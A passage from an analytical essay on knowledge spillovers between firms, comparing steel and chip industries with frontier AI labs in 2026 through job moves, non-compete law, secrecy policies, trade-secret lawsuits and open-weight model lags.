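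Atkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of office workers worked from home permanently, meetings would fall by 17.3 per cent and patent citations between offices by 5.2 per cent. If half did, the falls would be 35.1 and 11.8 per cent. They could not check this against the pandemic, because people also stopped meeting then for reasons other than remote work. The calculation also assumes that everyone stays in Silicon Valley. Meetings would fall further if people moved away, and less if they made an effort to meet.

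Evidence from Tokyo also suggests that firms form fewer new ties if their workers seldom cross paths. Chen, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Physical co-presence of workers is linked with the evolution of interfirm networks*, combined 2019 phone data with records of who bought from whom among 196,317 firms. If workers from two small areas of the city were twice as likely to be in the same place at the same time, the odds that firms in those areas began trading the following year were about 1.9 per cent higher. The chance of meeting made no measurable difference to whether existing trade ended. Catalini found the same pattern among the laboratories at Jussieu. But Chen and colleagues measured trade, not know-how, and the firms may have had other reasons to trade.

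*Cities aren't the innovation incubators they used to be*, in Works in Progress, argues the opposite, that cheap travel and the internet have made local encounters less important and that worries about remote work are overdone. It cites a 2017 study of Norwegian firms, in which firms in big cities were no more likely than others to have met an important innovation partner by chance. But the study asked about business partners, so it would not have counted an engineer who passed on a useful remark in a café.

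Remote work may also change how much know-how moves through hiring. While the retailer's offices were closed, about 1.2 per cent of the engineers who had been on one-building teams left each month for better jobs, compared with 0.9 per cent of those from split teams. By the end of the closure, almost a quarter of the one-building engineers and a sixth of the others had left for better jobs. Emanuel and colleagues think other employers wanted the skills these engineers had learned from their neighbours. The share of the retailer's recruits who were under 29 also fell, from more than half when the offices were open to less than a third while they were closed. A firm that can't easily train people at a distance has reason to hire people trained at other firms, who bring know-how with them. The study does not show how many of these moves were between competitors.

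The claim that remote work reduces leakage to rivals is therefore only an inference. Engineers who have fewer chance meetings and make fewer acquaintances should have fewer people to ask. Those who hear less about other groups' projects also have less to pass on. But the steel managers traded know-how by phone with people they already knew, and engineers can do that from home. If remote work does reduce leakage, the effect may take years to appear, as old contacts retire or change fields and younger engineers make fewer new ones.

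Engineers may also move some of the lost talk to online groups for their speciality. An answer there can reach people at many firms, including firms the engineer would never have visited. But he can't see who is reading, and he leaves a record that his employer might find, so he will probably be more guarded than with a friend, whom he can still message privately.

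## How far do AI labs resemble the industries that were studied?

The frontier labs of late 2026 resemble Silicon Valley's chip firms more than the steel mills. The leading American labs are close together, their researchers often move between them, and employers in California can't enforce non-compete clauses. But the labs forbid much of the talk that steel managers approved of. They also have more to lose from it, because some of their most valuable methods take only a few sentences to explain.

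### What a lab has to hide

Many of the secrets a lab keeps from its rivals are algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system. The study, for the American research organisation RAND, leaves out computing power, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

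One example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Earlier language networks mostly worked through a text one word after another. A transformer takes in all the words together and works out, for each word, how much every other word matters to it. The central step fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The network computes three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value, and Q, K and V are the tables that hold them. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for every pair of words. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax then turns each word's scores into weights that add up to 1, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each word takes in the values of the others in proportion to these weights.

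Another example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers described the method in 2017. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival that had learned it before then could have improved every language model it trained from then on, though it would not have gained a finished model.

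Participants in the RAND study thought that an insight as compact as the transformer's attention step could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other insights are whole training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could pass on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. But their best-known examples are public, and methods that fit neatly into a paper may be easier to explain in conversation than those the labs have kept secret.

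### What it takes to use an insight

An AI insight may be as short as the tips steel managers swapped by phone and worth far more, but only to someone with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers to use it. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose models matched leading American ones on several tests, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts have estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

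These costs protect a lab from amateurs but hardly from other frontier labs, which already have the computers and the people. Two such labs are in much the same position as two minimills running the same caster. They may use different code and chips, so they would still have to adapt a borrowed method, but they know how to do that.

Some insights also give an advantage for only weeks, while others may give one for years, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A lab with a secret method that halves that requirement again is therefore about eight months ahead of average progress. By comparison, the minimill with the special rolling method kept its advantage for several years.

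If an insight stays useful only briefly, engineers could be more willing to share it or more careful with it. They lose little by telling a rival what it will find out next month, and the steel managers were more willing to help a caller who could get the answer elsewhere. But if an insight is worth most in its first few months, and the labs are racing to release models, those months may be like the weeks before a government contract, when the aerospace engineers stopped trading.

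### What the experts feared

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in AI research, AI safety, hardware and security about how insights might leak. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part separately in their own time. Beforehand, the experts filled in an assessment of which attackers could use which routes. The attackers ranged from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state agency with a thousand specialists and up to $1 billion.

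The experts rated risks from personnel and from human intelligence (getting secrets out of people) as highly feasible at all five levels of attacker. They worried most about human intelligence, especially employees letting something slip in casual conversation, at a conference or at a social event. Breschi and Lissoni doubted that similar exchanges happen very often among engineers.

The ratings don't settle that dispute. Each expert answered yes or no on whether each route could work, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5. A high score therefore means that most of the experts thought a route could work, not that people use it often. The experts were also thinking about adversaries. If an engineer answered a friend's question and got a useful answer back a month later, the first answer would count as a leak in this scheme, and nobody asked what the lab gained.

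### Neighbours who change jobs

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs within about 40 miles to the south. All four are inside the area where Atkin and colleagues tracked phones, but Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, is based in London. Staff can trade know-how without working near each other, as the steel managers showed, but being close gives them more chances to make new contacts.

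Researchers also often move between the labs. Axios, in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, reported in August 2026 that Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, had left it for Anthropic. Lilian Weng had just become the fourth co-founder within a year to leave Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up, and was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Several researchers Meta had recruited at great expense soon left.

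News about famous researchers changing labs may exaggerate how often ordinary researchers move. Figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks technical talent, cover more people. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Together, these three rivals hired three fifths of the leavers. The figures do not measure what share of DeepMind's staff left.

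In November 2026 Catherine Wu, who had led the product side of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, joined OpenAI within days of leaving, as Mint reported in *Who is Cat Wu?*. OpenAI sells a competing tool. Wu had also left Anthropic in 2025 for the coding start-up Cursor, but soon returned. Someone who moves like this has former colleagues at three companies, and in Aalborg former colleagues were the most common kind of informal contact.

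Recruiting may spread know-how even when nobody changes jobs. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of prospective hires. No court has ruled on the claim yet. But interviews are an obvious place for know-how to leak, since candidates want to impress, and a company can interview ten people for every one it hires.

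### Contracts and pay

California's rule against non-compete clauses covers the labs as it covered the chip firms. British courts enforce these clauses if they restrict employees no more than the employer reasonably needs. TechSpot reports that, according to former DeepMind employees, staff on projects such as Google's Gemini models often have six-month clauses and senior researchers may have year-long ones. Some spend that time on "garden leave", receiving full pay but unable to start the new job.

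At the pace measured up to 2023, the computing power needed for a given performance would fall by almost two thirds in a year, so a researcher who waited that long would arrive with partly outdated know-how. The noncompete clauses evidently don't stop people from leaving DeepMind for rivals, although some of those who left may have worked in California, where the clauses are void. Garden leave also doesn't prevent people from phoning friends at rival labs.

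British employers may soon lose this protection. On 9 October 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced plans to restrict non-compete clauses, after start-up founders complained that the clauses slowed their hiring. The law firm Goodwin Procter expects the details in early 2027 (*UK Non-Competes*, 2026). More than five million British workers have such clauses (The Irish Times, *The career costs of non-competes*, 2026). A government working paper had already listed fewer knowledge spillovers among the drawbacks of non-competes in November 2025, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (*Employment and pensions*). The government therefore sees a public benefit in some of what a lab would call leakage.

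Some of DeepMind's British contracts also barred staff from ever criticising the company, IBTimes UK reported in *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. On 30 October 2026 an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the ban against people who leave, and Google later said that new hires' contracts no longer extend it beyond their employment. The ban covered criticism, not technical methods, but it may have made former staff more careful about discussing their work.

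Researchers want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before the companies go public, according to Axios. Owning shares gives them a reason to protect the company's secrets, but a weaker one than the value of the shares suggests, because the labs are so large. Suppose a researcher has $10 million of shares in a lab worth $1 trillion, and lets slip something that lowers its value by 0.1 per cent. The lab loses $1 billion in value and the researcher loses $10,000, or one part in 100,000 of the loss. The engineer in the earlier example, who had a 0.1 per cent stake in his firm's profit, bore one part in 1,000.

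Researchers who change labs may keep shares in the old one, and Axios reports that AI companies also invest in each other. Cornish investors similarly owned parts of several mines, but the incentive to share knowledge is much weaker among AI labs. If an AI company owns a tenth of a rival and a leaked insight moves $100 million of profit to that rival, the company gets back only $10 million through its stake and still loses $90 million.

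Some researchers also expect AI systems to take over part of their work, which would weaken their bargaining power. They therefore have less reason to think about favours they might need in ten years, and more reason to profit from what they know now.

### What the labs allow

Top managers at the minimills approved of know-how trading, but the AI labs take nearly the opposite position on their most sensitive work. The Wall Street Journal reported in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers it suspected of passing information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security staff had asked to look at their personal phones. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, but the researchers dispute this and say they never shared anything confidential.

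The outsider worked for a nonprofit, not a rival, so the case shows what people risk by talking but not that researchers at competing labs trade know-how. One of the three said colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If von Hippel was right about bans on trading, a strict rule would reduce exchanges, but people might judge the remaining ones less carefully because they couldn't ask a manager what was safe to say.

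The labs have also become more reluctant to publish. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. Zeki's researchers suggest that this made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research, but its staff were also getting very large offers elsewhere at the time. A paper published after an embargo has lost much of its value as a secret, as von Hippel suspected was true of the results the Cleveland ironmasters published. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' two famous examples might have stayed private for longer under today's rules.

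Some people in the field dislike the change. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes a meeting of researchers and company staff in San Francisco where the main worry was that talent, computing power and data were concentrating in a few closed labs. Some labs still publish, and DeepSeek has released detailed technical reports on its models. An American lab that stops publishing can still read those reports, so its secrecy need not reduce what it learns from others.

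### Shared suppliers and inspectors

Steel firms could hardly keep process changes from the people who sold and repaired their equipment. AI labs rent computers from the same cloud providers. A provider can see how much computing a lab uses and when. From that it may be able to guess when a training run takes place, but it learns little about the method.

Outside evaluators, who check whether models are dangerous, can learn much more. In October 2026, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were worried that evaluators working inside the companies might take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic agreed to give people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models,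 much the same access as employees have, but told its staff not to discuss some subjects with them, including model architectures, because of a high risk of leaks.

Evaluators who work for several labs resemble the consulting engineers who designed Cleveland's blast furnaces. But labs don't hire evaluators to improve the product, and evaluators known for passing on secrets would lose access. Still, judging a model's risk can require information that the lab considers secret.

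### Know-how in code and logs

Steel engineers carried most of their know-how in their heads, whereas AI labs keep much of theirs in code, documents and messages. In a Reuters report that The Indian Express published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, five people familiar with OpenAI said it stored most of its code in one shared repository. Anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub.

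OpenAI describes its current practice differently. It says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain critical details of its models. One of the five people also said that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work. Most of this is the company's own account of its security, which outsiders can do little to check.

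AI labs say that AI systems now do part of their research. When an AI system runs an experiment, it leaves code, results and often a written trail of its reasoning, including failures that an engineer might never have written down. These records help colleagues catch up, and would help rivals too if they leaked. AI systems may also make first-hand experience less valuable. If a system can turn a brief description into working code and test it overnight, a remark from a friend at another lab is more useful than it was to a steel engineer, who still had to rebuild a roller. It is uncertain how well AI systems can do this for frontier methods.

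AI tools can also spread know-how inside a company by searching material that was once too large and tangled for one person to read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal assistants might show users things they have no permission to see. Their main remedy is to divide the company so that fewer people know everything. This leaves each researcher with less to leak, but also with less knowledge to use in their own work. The experts they consulted agreed on the basic measures but disagreed about whether the strictest ones, such as limits on travel and remote work, were worth the loss of collaboration.

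Written records give an employer one advantage, because it can log who opened a file, though not what that person later says in casual conversation.

In the table, the last column gives the likely effect of each feature of the labs on leakage, compared with steel.

| Feature | Steel | Silicon Valley chips | AI labs in late 2026 | Effect on leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Mills scattered; managers met at association meetings | Firms close together | Leading American labs within about 40 miles; DeepMind in London | More |
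| Job moves | Less frequent than in chips | Frequent | Frequent among a small group of researchers | More |
| Non-compete law | Varied by state | Void in California | Void in California; reported clauses of six months to a year at DeepMind in Britain, where reform is pending | More in California; delayed in Britain |
| Pay | Engineers had little stake in the firm's profit | Salaries, plus shares in some start-ups | Very high pay and large shareholdings | Slightly less while people stay; unclear once they leave |
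| Managers' attitude | Approved of trading, with few rules | Most came to accept high turnover | Strict rules on sensitive work; OpenAI has fired people over them | Less, but what remains is better hidden |
| Publication | Little practical know-how in print | Public technical data important | Formerly open; some papers now delayed | Less through papers; private talk worth more |
| Common suppliers | Equipment makers noticed changes and told others | Many specialised suppliers | Shared cloud providers, investors and outside evaluators | More routes, which contracts partly close |
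| Form of know-how | Many small fixes, mostly in engineers' heads | Partly public, partly private | Some insights fit in a sentence; much else is in code and logs | More |
| What a rival needs to use it | Similar equipment and skills | Chip-making equipment and skills | Computing power, data and experienced staff, which other frontier labs have | Less to outsiders; little difference between frontier labs |
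| How long a secret keeps its value | Several years in the best-documented case | Probably shorter, since the technology moved faster | From weeks to years | Either way: cheaper to share, but costly in the first months |

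## What do the findings predict about leakage among AI labs?

If researchers at rival AI labs behave like the engineers in the older studies, they swap small fixes, withhold the methods their lab depends on, and help rivals most by changing jobs. The older findings support seven predictions, some of which apply to AI labs better than others. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits several of these predictions but tests none of them, because it shows when a rival had a method but not how the rival got it.

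### What researchers will share

The findings suggest that researchers will share small engineering fixes and hold back central secrets. Schrader's steel managers tended to refuse when the information mattered to their own firm, and to help when the caller could have found the answer elsewhere. A researcher can apply the same test when a friend at another lab asks why training keeps crashing on a new type of chip. The test is harder to apply to methods, because a valuable method may look minor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grouped some of their experts' comments under insights as ideas, including comments about ideas that someone could explain in a 30-minute call and about the importance of knowing what does not work. A researcher may mention a failed experiment without thinking of it as a secret.

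So the prediction is probably right about what researchers share deliberately, but less reliable about what they reveal unintentionally. The prediction would be wrong if rivals regularly began using methods central to one lab's models within weeks, with no publication, product or new recruit to explain how they learned them.

Von Hippel's payoff model suggests which techniques rival labs would keep trading. R is what a lab earns from a technique that its rival also has, and ΔR is the extra it earns from being the only one that has it. Trading lasts only if δ, the present value of a dollar due at the next exchange, is at least ΔR/R.

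Suppose two labs each have a training trick that the other would find on its own after T weeks. Until then, a trick saves any lab that uses it $2 million a week in computing. A lab that has a trick to itself also wins customers with a cheaper or better model. Customers are slow to switch, so this extra gain starts at nothing and grows by $100,000 a week for every week the lead lasts. Over T weeks it averages $50,000 × T a week. In millions of dollars,

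R = 2T, ΔR = 0.05T², and so ΔR/R = T/40

| Rival would find the trick in | R | ΔR | ΔR/R | Worth trading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | $6 million | $0.45 million | 0.075 | Yes, even if another exchange is unlikely |
| 52 weeks | $104 million | $135 million | 1.3 | Never |

With these numbers, the longest lead worth trading is 40 weeks for labs that value the next exchange as much as this one, and 18 weeks if δ is 0.45, the earlier figure for engineers who often change jobs. The length of the lead matters only because customers respond more to a long lead than to a short one. If the extra gain were the same every week, T would cancel out and both tricks would have the same ratio. A researcher on the phone is unlikely to know how customers respond, or how long the other lab would need.

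Researchers should also share less before major releases, as aerospace engineers did before big government contracts. Suppose a launch falls within the three weeks and being first with the trick would win another $10 million of business. ΔR then rises from $0.45 million to $10.45 million, well above R, so the researcher should say nothing until after the launch.

This may be hard to observe, because the labs release models so often. The research organisation Epoch AI lists three OpenAI releases (GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) in the 11 weeks from 5 February to 23 April 2026. If OpenAI's researchers went quiet for four weeks before each launch, they would have had only about three of those 11 weeks to talk freely. AI researchers, unlike the aerospace engineers, may be quiet almost all the time, in which case nobody would see a change before a launch. It would count against the prediction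 if researchers talked just as freely in the last weeks before a launch as in the weeks after it.

Safety know-how will probably spread between AI labs more freely than know-how about making models more capable. The steel managers seemed more willing to help with safety rules than with most other matters. An accident at one AI lab could lead to stricter rules for all of them, so a lab may lose nothing by telling a rival about a danger.

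But AI labs cannot always separate safety research from capability research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind together published a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly as a way to get AI systems to do what people want. The same method later made chatbots much more useful and so much easier to sell. A lab that has seen this happen may guard its safety research as closely as its other work. The prediction would be wrong if labs kept publishing ways to make models more capable while withholding dangers they had found.

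### Who will share with whom

A lab that is well ahead should gain least from trading, because it gives up a large advantage for little in return, and the steel firms behaved this way. On Epoch AI's index, the leading labs look close enough to trade with each other. The best models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had released by mid-April 2026 scored 157.7, 156.6, 156.2 and 155.1, and the uncertainty range for each score spanned at least ten points. But an overall score does not show who is ahead in a particular technique, and a lab that trails overall may still have something the others want.

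It would be evidence against this prediction if researchers at a leading lab often helped friends at much weaker labs and got nothing back. Such help is plausible because it maintains the researcher's friendship, and the advantage it gives away belongs to the lab.

Engineers who change labs should spread more know-how than engineers who talk to friends at other labs. Breschi and Lissoni found that distance had much less effect on patent citations once they accounted for job moves and shared patents. A recruit remembers hundreds of experiments and can use that knowledge every day, whereas a friend answers one question. Labs in California can also do little to stop people from leaving, but they can fire people for talking. However, an insight that fits in a sentence can spread without anyone changing jobs, so talk may matter more in AI than in the industries the economists studied. The prediction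 that job moves spread more than talk would be wrong if secret methods reached labs that had hired nobody from the source lab as quickly as they reached labs that had.

Most of what leaks from AI labs should pass through a few well-connected people, just as gatekeepers brought in most of the outside news at the laboratories Allen studied. But a lab that keeps its projects separate limits what any one person knows, so its best-connected people may have little to tell their friends elsewhere. If most leaks came from ordinary staff with one outside friend each, watching the gatekeepers would miss most of them.

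Leakage should also be greatest among labs in the same area, here the San Francisco Bay Area. Jaffe and colleagues found that inventors cited their neighbours' patents unusually often, but most citations still came from elsewhere. Nearby labs should therefore hear of a secret method first, but distant labs may still hear of it. If a method reached London or Hangzhou as quickly as it reached a nearby lab, that would be evidence against this prediction.

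### How fast others catch up

Frontier labs mostly keep their models' weights private, while some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. The gap between the two kinds of model roughly measures how fast others catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January; its earlier estimate was three months. According to *Open-weight models*, the gap is wider in some skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

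*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different test, the Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis, and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, still well behind the best closed model, which scored 60. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* goes back further, using WeirdML, a test made up of unusual machine-learning tasks.

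| Comparison of open-weight with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's level on WeirdML, matched by Meta's Llama 3 405B | More than a year |
| Epoch's Capabilities Index, earlier estimate | 3 months |
| Epoch's Capabilities Index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.4, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch's test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
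| Epoch's index of cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The short lags may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests, and the private tests suggested a gap almost twice as large. This may be partly because developers can tune a model to a public test. But private testers often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a host that runs a model badly makes it look worse than it is.

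None of this shows how the know-how travelled. A developer that matches a closed model four months later has also had to train a model, so the useful information may have arrived long before, or not at all. It could have come from a published paper, a recruit or a friend. The developer could also have trained its model on the closed model's answers, a method called distillation, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count among the innovations behind DeepSeek's success. Or its researchers may have worked out the know-how themselves, as people often do when they read the same papers and have similar computers.

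The estimates suggest a limit on what local talk can explain. Most of the strongest open-weight models on Epoch's list come from Chinese companies, such as Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose staff do not meet OpenAI's researchers by chance in San Francisco. If these companies can get within four months of the leading models, catching up quickly does not require chance meetings. Their researchers may have former classmates and colleagues in California, but nobody has measured how much know-how passes through those ties.

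Near-ties between the frontier labs are also weak evidence about leakage. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026, and the two models scored within a point of each other on Epoch's index. Two labs could get that result by sharing all their know-how or by working independently with similar chips.

### Reasoning models

When several labs adopt the same method at about the same time, it looks more like leakage. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls it the first really capable open reasoning model, though it did not fully catch up. By the end of February 2025 xAI and Anthropic had also released reasoning models, bringing the total to four companies within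 six months.

In this case, rivals probably learned most of what they needed to start from the product itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues classify insights partly by observability, or how easily an outsider can detect them, and give the idea of reasoning models as an easily noticed example. Some training tricks leave no visible trace, but anybody who used o1-preview could see that it thought for longer and did better on hard problems. A rival that had doubted the approach could then assign people to it. DeepSeek also published its method in January 2025, though a lab that released its own reasoning model a few weeks later must have done most of the work already.

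Talk between researchers could have produced the same sequence, and so could several labs already pursuing the same idea. Knowing when each lab began its project would help tell these explanations apart. A lab that began after September 2024 could have been reacting to the launch. One that began earlier either had the idea independently or heard about it from somebody, and its hiring records and researchers' accounts might show which. The labs have not published records of this kind.

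### The trade-secret suits

Lawsuits have so far shown little about model training, though they should be better evidence because a court can make a company hand over its files. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, written by a partner in an American law firm, describes a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against OpenAI. In the summer of 2025 eight engineers and executives allegedly left xAI for OpenAI in quick succession, and xAI accused two of them of copying source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted their offers. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case because xAI had described what the employees did before joining OpenAI but not what OpenAI did, though she let xAI try again.

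By then xAI had also damaged its own case by obtaining a court order that kept one of the two, Xuechen Li, from starting work at OpenAI. OpenAI then withdrew his offer, and since he never worked there, xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used what he took.

Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* reports that the second attempt rested on one event, a recruiting presentation to OpenAI in which Li allegedly described xAI's methods for the later stages of training Grok 4. In June 2026 Lin dismissed this version too and did not allow another. She held that even if Li had disclosed secrets, a company that passively receives them has not "acquired" them in the legal sense. She also held that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. xAI gave notice of an appeal in July,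 and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs, according to Blumberg in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. The appeal was apparently still undecided at the start of December.

On this reading of the law, a candidate who volunteers a former employer's secrets takes a much bigger risk than a lab that only listens. California's courts also refuse to assume that a recruit will inevitably use what he knows, because that would amount to a non-compete clause. Labs therefore find it very hard to sue over know-how that people carry in their heads to a new employer. This fits the prediction that job moves matter most for leakage, but doesn't confirm it.

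If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that a stolen method had gone into OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden suggests this may be impossible without access to the defendant's internal records, and cites a 2019 case about self-driving cars as the best precedent. WeRide's former chief executive had allegedly copied its code and founded a competitor, which showed advanced driving abilities ten weeks after a former employee's last day at WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time, and the court accepted this as a reason to act before trial. The argument is weak for AI labs because they all improve fast and rivals often match a new model within months.

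Apple's July 2026 suit against OpenAI is about devices, not models. Mekelburg's *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role* reported on 1 December that Apple now lists at least 481 secrets about hardware and design, and says OpenAI also took information on product strategy, costs and sales. OpenAI says it has no need of them. In October it agreed not to use the disputed information during the case, after the judge said he was "highly likely" to order this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. The agreement also requires OpenAI to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices. Apple's lawyer told the court that there were only "a few bad apples" among the people OpenAI had hired from Apple. That sounds like the prediction that a few people carry most of what leaves a firm, but lawyers name the people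 they have evidence against, and others may also have taken information.

OpenAI responded with its own suit in late November. *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that an employee who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI had moved more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts and told senior Apple executives about an unreleased product. Apple denies obtaining confidential information this way. Neither side has proved its allegations, and the trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027. If both sides' allegations are true, know-how flowed in each direction, but neither company describes an exchange of favours.

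Lawsuits also give a biased picture of how know-how leaves a firm. Companies sue over copied files because their computers record who copied them. If two friends discuss a training method over dinner, the employer may never find out, and without evidence it has no case. We would therefore expect no suits over conversation whether such talk is rare or common.

### What labs share about safety

Labs share some safety findings with rivals, mostly through formal channels. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. Labs also discuss risks in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. People attending it commented on the security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up, so the labs' staff have indirectly advised each other on keeping secrets.

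This fits the prediction about safety know-how, but agreements and publications are weak evidence of private help. Labs also have a reason to share safety work publicly even if their researchers tell each other nothing in private, because it earns them goodwill from governments and customers. If two labs fix the same fault in the same month, they may have discussed it, read the same paper, hired the same person or noticed it separately. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who deny leaking anything, which suggests that a lab may treat as a leak what its researchers consider safety work.

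### What secrecy is worth, and what it costs

People who worry about security read the evidence as a warning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that leaked insights could let an adversary make years of AI progress in much less time. Methods that developers apply after the main training run are a particular concern because they are cheap. A small team could use one to strengthen a model that anyone can download, and such models are only months behind the frontier.

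Others think that rivals soon rediscover most secrets, and that a lab that closes itself off mainly slows itself down. The short lags support this view, as does the older evidence that firms with nothing to offer get little help. The labs also depend on each other more than most competitors do. Axios describes them as a tightly connected ecosystem whose companies buy each other's services. It adds that research programmes depend on trust and teams that work together for a long time.

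The two sides disagree mainly about how much time a leak saves the recipient. It may often save another frontier lab a few weeks, but it could save years for a government programme that has plenty of computers and less experienced staff. A lab may therefore be right to worry little about rival labs and a great deal about foreign intelligence services, although the same careless remark can reach both.

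The security measures that protect against the strongest adversaries also disrupt research the most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Much of the difference between levels is how strictly the lab compartmentalizes its knowledge.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | How the lab divides its knowledge | Effect on work |
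|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No special division | Minimal |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal staff | Formal compartments, each with its own confidentiality agreement; no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Encryption separates compartments; staff report relationships and work remotely only from approved places | Likely to reshape how the lab operates |
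| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments; no remote work on insights; limits on travel | Severe |

Insights are harder to protect than model weights. A lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers without disrupting most people's work, but it can protect insights only by restricting what people say, write and carry. Several experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential. Few disputed that labs need security or that some measures slow research, but they disagreed about whether the added security justified the delay.

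Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate how much each level would slow research. If strict secrecy slowed a lab's research by 10 per cent, the lab would lose about five weeks of progress a year. Secrecy would then help it stay ahead only if leaks would otherwise have brought its rivals forward by more than that. A lab whose secrets last a month at best could hardly gain unless it were losing several at a time, but one with a method that nobody else would find for a year could gain a lot. This calculation leaves out the harm a hostile state might do with a leaked method, which would not show up in the lab's profits.

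The loss may be greatest among the people who connect a lab's teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the ban on working in two compartments to be particularly difficult for AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. At the highest level of security, the engineer in Ireland might never have seen the colleague's failed catheter in which he or she noticed a useful technique.
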